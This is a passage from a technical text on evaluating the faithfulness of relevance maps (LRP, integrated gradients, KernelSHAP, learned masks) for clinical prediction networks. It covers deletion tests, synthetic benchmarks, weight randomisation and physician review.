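| 3 | 0 | No | Only the ranking | No |
| 0 | 3 | No | No | Yes |

The map in the top row is the most useful because it reveals the model's fault. A faithful map of a bad model should look clinically wrong. If doctors chose the map they found most convincing, they would pick one that assigns relevance to lactate, and the hospital would keep the faulty model.

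Researchers can check conservation by adding up the relevance scores. Checking whether the scores are faithful to the model is much harder, because nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network. Researchers mostly test faithfulness by deleting inputs, building data in which the answer is known, or randomising the network's weights.

### Deleting the highest scores first

As in the earlier tests on film reviews, a deletion test replaces inputs with a neutral value, starting with the highest score, and checks how quickly the output falls. In the one-neuron sepsis model, respiratory rate, albumin and pulse contribute 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0 to a logit of 1.2. Replacing each with its average gives:

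| Order of deletion | Start | One deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate, albumin, pulse | 1.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Pulse, albumin, respiratory rate | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −3.0 |

Scores that rank the inputs correctly do better on this test, but the test uses only their order. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 would give the same result as 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, point out that inputs with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores. They therefore delete inputs until those removed account for a set share of the total score, such as 10% or 20%, instead of deleting a fixed number.

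A deletion test that replaces values with the average can't detect the problem with reference values that input scaling creates. When the data are standardised, an average lactate becomes zero, so LRP-0 gives it a score of zero. Replacing that lactate with the average also changes nothing, so the test appears to support the score.

An output that stays the same after a deletion is also ambiguous, because hourly readings repeat much of the same information and the network may get it from the readings that remain. Retraining the network after each deletion, a method Ismail and colleagues attribute to Hooker and co-workers, avoids testing a network on data unlike its training data. But it tests a new network instead of the original, and the new one can learn to rely on the remaining data.

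Higgs and colleagues describe a study in which Kim and co-workers (2022) applied LRP to a recurrent network that predicts concentrations of fine-particle air pollution. A small subset of variables and time steps accounted for about 80% of the relevance, and a network retrained on that subset predicted about as well as the original. This is good evidence that LRP can help select inputs, but it doesn't show that the original network relied on the selected inputs, because the discarded ones may carry much the same information.

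Wang and colleagues ran a coarser version of this test on their intensive-care model. Predictions were best with all the data, followed by the top-scoring half, a random half, and the bottom-scoring half. A ranking with many mistakes could also produce this order if the top half contained somewhat more useful data than the bottom half.

### Deletion creates patients who could not exist

The patient with a blood pressure of 90/60 has a mean pressure of 70. If a test replaces only the systolic pressure with 120, the record becomes 120/60 with a mean of 70, although the usual formula gives 80. No monitor would report this combination. The prediction may change because the systolic pressure mattered, or because the network was never trained on such a record.

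Networks can fail badly on unfamiliar records. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) applied a mortality model trained in Boston to patients in Amsterdam. Its AUROC was 0.942 in Boston, on data that overlapped its training set, and 0.489 in Amsterdam, which is no better than guessing. They attribute the drop to differences in patients and measurement practice. Artificially deleting values could make a record differ even more from the training data than changing hospitals does.

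In *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021) replace either a whole signal or one window of it with a value the user chooses, and measure how much the network's output changes. They object to Shapley methods that assume independent inputs, since heart and breathing signals affect each other. Their own procedure has a similar problem when it flattens one signal and leaves the other unchanged, because a living patient would not have a flat heart trace and normal breathing.

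It helps to delete related variables together, and Higgs and colleagues suggest perturbing "super-features", groups of variables that behave as one physical unit. For example, one could replace all three of a patient's blood pressures together over several hours. The test then measures the effect of blood pressure as a whole, but does not check how the map divides relevance among the three pressures.

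Ho and colleagues instead use a table that, after the first column, contains only the change in each variable since the previous hour, so setting a cell to zero means "no change". This is a more natural way to delete a value than entering an average, but it can still produce unrealistic records. Suppose a child's pulse is 100, 100, 130 and 100, so the changes are 0, 30 and −30. Deleting the rise makes the pulse drop from 100 to 70, while deleting the fall leaves it at 130 for the rest of the stay.

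### Time series with a known answer

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which cells contain useful information. In earlier work, Ismail and colleagues hid a block of informative cells in random series. They then extended this design to 70 artificial datasets, most with 50 variables and 50 time steps. They compared ten attribution methods on LSTMs, temporal convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

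Most combinations of network and method did poorly. They often found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps, including those that were pure noise. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. For LSTMs, deleting the highest-scoring input cells reduced accuracy about as much as deleting input cells at random.

Ismail and colleagues also conclude from the benchmark that a steep drop in accuracy in a deletion test doesn't show that a method has found what the model uses. In most cases, the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall, meaning they highlighted many noisy cells and missed many informative ones. This could happen if a method finds a few decisive cells and scores the rest badly.

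Their own standard relies on knowing which cells are informative, but they acknowledge that the network may not need all of them. If any 5 of 20 informative cells are enough for a correct answer, a network might use only 5, and a perfectly faithful map would have a recall of 25%. The addition and subtraction tasks for LSTMs are better in this respect, because no network can solve them without using both numbers.

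The 2020 results did not include LRP, although they did include DeepLIFT, a related method. An earlier comparison, *Towards A Rigorous Evaluation Of XAI Methods On Time Series* (Schlegel, 2019), included both. In its preliminary experiments, Shapley values worked robustly for every model, while the performance of LRP, DeepLIFT and gradients depended on the model. This is consistent with LRP needing different rules for LSTM gates and for attention.

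Ismail and colleagues proposed a correction called temporal saliency rescaling. It scores each time step by masking it and measuring how much the whole map changes. At the important steps, it scores each variable the same way, then multiplies the two scores. This substantially improved the maps on their artificial data, but the products no longer add up to the output or to a difference from a reference.

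### An answer key from physics

Higgs and colleagues had a stricter standard for Lorenz-63, a chaotic system whose three equations began as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below. Because the equations are known, one can calculate exactly, without using the network, how a small change in each variable will affect the system a short time later.

They built a separate reference for each family of methods. For plain gradients, the reference is the true rate of change. For gradient times input and LRP, it is the true rate multiplied by the variable's current value. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, it is the true rate averaged along a path from the mean state. The two attribution families scored as follows, where 1 is perfect:

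| Measure | Against the family's own reference | Against the other family's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scores with the correct sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation between sizes of scores | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The 0.86–0.99 range excludes the positive-only LRP rule, which matched less well. So LRP-ε and integrated gradients can both be accurate while disagreeing about which variable matters most. This supports treating them as measures of different things, but it is weaker evidence that LRP gives a good explanation, because the LRP reference uses the formula for gradient times input, which LRP-ε already approximates in a ReLU network.

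The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance. But for six of the seven methods, the scores matched the physics worst in the stable regions, where forecasts tended to be most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong relationships.

Some of the disagreement with the physics comes from the network rather than the attribution methods. A plain gradient is the network's exact rate of change, so when it differs from the physics, the network is wrong, and a faithful method should then disagree with the physics-based reference. The comparison therefore tests the network and the explanation together, as does a doctor's opinion of a relevance map. Medicine has no equations precise enough to build such a reference. The network also took just three numbers from a single moment, so the experiment didn't test how LRP passes relevance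 back through time.

### Randomising the weights

A trained network and a network with random weights make different predictions, so their explanations should differ too. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used this idea, which they credit to Adebayo and co-workers, in *When Explanations Lie* to test methods that replace the gradient with special propagation rules. They randomised the last layer, recomputed the explanation, and measured its similarity to the original. They then repeated this down the network, randomising one more layer each time.

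This test, run on 200 photographs and three image networks, produced the unchanged maps described earlier for positive-only LRP. Deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods failed in the same way. For a photograph containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT passed the test, and so does LRP-0, which the study treats as a gradient method.

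A small calculation shows why the positive-only rule fails. Suppose each layer has two neurons. One passes 70% of its relevance to A and 30% to B in the layer below, and the other passes 40% to A and 60% to B. Every layer has the same shares. Start with all the relevance on one neuron for sepsis and on the other for kidney injury:

| Layers passed | A's share for sepsis | A's share for kidney injury | Difference |
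|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 2 | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
| 4 | 57.5% | 56.7% | 0.8 points |

Relevance is conserved exactly at every layer, but after four layers the two explanations are practically the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long chain of such non-negative steps must converge in this way under fairly general conditions. Negative shares, which LRP-αβ includes, can prevent this convergence. In their experiments, however, LRP-αβ still converged with the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1, and larger values produced noisy maps.

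How serious this is for a clinical network depends on its depth and the types of layer it uses, because convergence is slower in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. The test is still necessary with the defences described earlier, such as using LRP-0 near the output. It takes a few minutes to randomise the output layer of a sepsis model and compare the relevance maps from before and after.

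The similarity measure needs care because randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, and Sixt and colleagues counted a reversed map as unchanged. That makes sense for identifying which pixels stand out, since the pattern stays the same. But for a doctor the change is large, because findings that were shown as raising the risk are now shown as lowering it.

Passing a test of whether the map changes with the model's weights proves little. Any method that uses the output weights will give a different map when they change, even if it loses relevance, as the printed FIR-LSTM formulas do. Maps can also stay similar without the method being at fault. LRP-0 gives zero relevance to an input of zero whatever the weights, so two maps of a mostly empty patient table will agree in most cells.

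### Learned masks and Shapley values in a children's hospital

Ho and colleagues explained an LSTM's predictions with two methods that don't use propagation rules, both applied to the table of 398 variables and their hourly changes. Their data came from 9,855 intensive care stays by 7,358 patients between 2009 and 2017, and 4% of the stays ended in death. The LSTM's AUROC was 0.93 after 12 hours, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 for two established severity scores.

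One method is the learned binary mask, which they introduced. The mask is a table of ones and zeros that is multiplied entry by entry with the patient's table, so a zero deletes a change. Optimisation searches for the mask with the fewest zeros that brings the predicted risk of death close to zero at every hour. The final entries must be 0 or 1 because a chest X-ray, for example, can't be half deleted. The search starts with values in between, pushes them towards 0 or 1, and then picks a cut-off for each hour.

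KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model with many combinations of inputs deleted. In one illustration, the predicted risk is 0.45 and the background risk is 0.15. The difference of 0.30 is the sum of 0.25 for a fall in heart rate, −0.15 for a rise in systolic pressure, and 0.20 for an unchanged dose of adrenaline.

The mask identifies which changes must be removed for the predicted risk to disappear. It doesn't give amounts, and it leaves out changes that lowered the risk, since deleting them would only raise it. KernelSHAP gives the amount each change added to or subtracted from the background risk. Ho and colleagues call the methods complementary for this reason and say that neither should count as more accurate. They also think that evaluation has to be qualitative because there is no ground truth to compare with.

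One can check each method against the question it is meant to answer, for example by searching for a smaller mask that also removes the predicted risk. But a deletion test would not be a fair way to choose between the methods, because the mask is built to do well on that test.

In Ho and colleagues' KernelSHAP, "missing" means "no change", so an unchanged dose of adrenaline has the same value whether it is present or missing, and its exact Shapley value would be zero. Yet they say that unchanged treatments can still receive scores, and that this is why KernelSHAP ranked 10 drugs among its 50 most important variables, compared with 4 for the mask. If the code works as the paper describes, those scores must come from errors in the approximation. Averaging absolute values over many hours would then increase the problem, because positive and negative errors can't cancel.

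The two lists of 50 had 39 variables in common, whereas two random lists would share about six. The shared variables were mostly vital signs, which change almost every hour, unlike most drugs. Both methods delete changes from the same model's input, so some of the overlap probably reflects how often each variable changes.

The clinical findings are similarly ambiguous. For a girl with seizures caused by bleeding inside the skull, pressure inside the skull ranked third, even though the model did not receive her diagnosis. This is encouraging, but doctors measure this pressure mainly when they already suspect such a problem. Among sepsis patients, 13 of the 15 most distinctive variables fitted medical expectations, and five were antibiotics. Ho and colleagues note that the antibiotics may stand out simply because sepsis patients receive them more often.

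### What each method costs and requires

The methods differ in practical ways too:

| | LRP | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Learned binary mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work per explanation | One backward pass | Typically 20–300 gradient calculations | Thousands of model runs | Up to 5,000 optimisation steps |
| Reference value | Implied by the rule and the scaling | Chosen openly | Chosen openly | Whatever counts as deleted |
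| Access to the model | Every layer, with a suitable rule for each | Gradients | Outputs only | Gradients |
| What the scores add up to | The output, if one includes the shares of biases and the stabiliser | Difference from the reference | Difference from the reference | Nothing |

According to Ho and colleagues, KernelSHAP usually uses 2 × the number of cells + 2,048 samples. For a Danish table of 816 cells, that would be 3,680 samples. In their own study, KernelSHAP took a median of 57 seconds to explain all the predictions for one patient, and the mask took 4.6 minutes. Making the predictions took about a tenth of a second.

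LRP is by far the fastest, but this matters less for tables of hospital data than for weather models with millions of inputs. If the model runs in a tenth of a second, even 50 gradient calculations should take well under a minute, and many hospital models update once an hour. Speed matters more when a system explains predictions for hundreds of patients every few minutes.

Access can be a bigger obstacle, because a hospital that buys a model may receive only its predictions, which rules out both LRP and integrated gradients. With full access, integrated gradients, unlike LRP, does not require choosing a rule for each gate or normalisation layer. However, it evaluates the model on many invented patients along the path from a reference to the real patient. LRP avoids this, but its scores can still depend on an implied comparison that no one chose.

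### When three methods agree

Pardo and colleagues chose integrated gradients as the main method for their model, an LSTM that reads 16 variables over 48 hours. They also computed scores with occlusion and Shapley values. They count agreement among all three methods on the most influential variables as evidence of "internal consistency". For mortality, the methods agreed strongly in all four of their databases.

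The phrase is fair if it means that the calculations are probably free of gross errors, since a reversed time axis or a sign mistake in one program would cause a mismatch. The agreement is much weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because the methods are not independent. They are applied to the same network and compare the patient with the same "typical patient" from the same unit.

If the model adds up separate contributions, all three methods must give identical scores. Agreement then shows that the model is roughly additive between the typical patient and this one. It can't show whether the typical patient is a sensible reference, because changing the reference would change all three sets of scores together. If the model used only the ward, all three methods would agree in attributing the prediction to the ward.

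Disagreement isn't always a sign of error either. Suppose a model raises the logit by 2 if the patient has low blood pressure or is receiving noradrenaline, and having both adds nothing more:

logit = 2 × min(1, low pressure + noradrenaline)

For a patient with both, compared with one who has neither, the scores are:

| Method | Low pressure | Noradrenaline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 |
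| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion gives zero because removing either finding alone changes nothing. All three results are correct, and the differences between them show that the model treats the findings as interchangeable. A team that accepted only maps on which the methods agree would lose this information. In the study, the methods disagreed about the minor variables in one discharge model whose output hardly changed with any input, and Pardo and colleagues sensibly advise caution in that case.

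They choose the reference carefully, rejecting an empty record because it would represent a patient with a blood pressure of 0 and a coma score of 0, below the scale's minimum of 3. They also confirm that the model they explain is exactly the one they evaluated, which is easy to get wrong.

One of Pardo and colleagues' automatic checks is harder to defend. If a patient died with low blood pressure while on vasopressors, the check requires the map to show those variables raising the predicted risk. A map that fails may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model does not use blood pressure. Pardo and colleagues write elsewhere that an anomalous explanation is a finding about the model, so a failed check should lead to an investigation of both the map and the model. Researchers who used the check to decide whether to trust the map would overlook the models that most need attention.

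The mortality maps also cover only the last 48 hours of a stay, when patients who die differ most from those about to leave. Strong agreement in those hours may not hold for predictions made days earlier.

### Asking doctors

In *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, Rucks, Korlakov and colleagues (2026) asked a physician to judge both the predictions and the explanations. Their convolutional networks use 22 laboratory values from the previous 14 days, plus five other features such as age, to estimate the risk of death within seven days. They developed the networks on 891 patients who had received blood stem cells from a donor. The explanations combine integrated gradients with temporal saliency rescaling.

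The physician had more than 30 years of experience with these transplants and reviewed 20 cases, including some the model got wrong. He found the maps generally understandable and medically plausible. But even when he agreed with the predicted risk, he often did so for different reasons. The maps gave high scores to urea and total protein, while he focused more on white blood cells and platelets, especially when he suspected a relapse.

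This difference could mean that the networks found a useful signal that doctors overlook, that they missed something doctors know, or that the maps misdescribe the networks. The review can't show which explanation is right. A first step would be to replace the platelet values with those of a similar but healthier patient and see whether the predicted risk falls.

The reference input may also help to explain why total protein scored highly so consistently. Rucks and colleagues did not standardise the laboratory values, and the article doesn't specify the reference for integrated gradients. If the reference was zero, the score for total protein describes a comparison with blood that contains no protein, and every patient would be far from that reference.

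In one case, a plausible map accompanied a doubtful prediction. Around day 13 after the transplant, the predicted risk of death within a week exceeded 70%, and the map highlighted signs of tissue damage and poor kidney function. The physician agreed that these mattered but still gave the patient a good chance of survival. The patient lived until day 69. Rucks and colleagues interpret the early warning as a sign that the system detected deterioration before the physician did. Over the seven days the prediction covered, however, the physician's estimate was closer to the outcome. One death can't settle whether a probability was right, but a doctor persuaded by the map would have overestimated the risk.

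People who find a map plausible do not necessarily make better decisions with it. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-workers (2018), who showed people the same models with their workings either visible or hidden. Seeing the workings brought no practical benefit and did some harm, apparently because of information overload. A map of several hundred cells could easily have the same effect on a busy ward.

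To test whether relevance maps improve doctors' decisions, a trial could randomly assign doctors to see either a predicted risk alone or the same risk with a relevance map, and compare their decisions. The cases would have to include wrong predictions, because if every prediction were right, a map that merely made doctors trust the model more would appear to improve their decisions. A third group could see a convincing map taken from another patient with a similar risk. If those doctors did as well as the ones who saw the real map, the benefit could not have come from what the scores revealed about the model.
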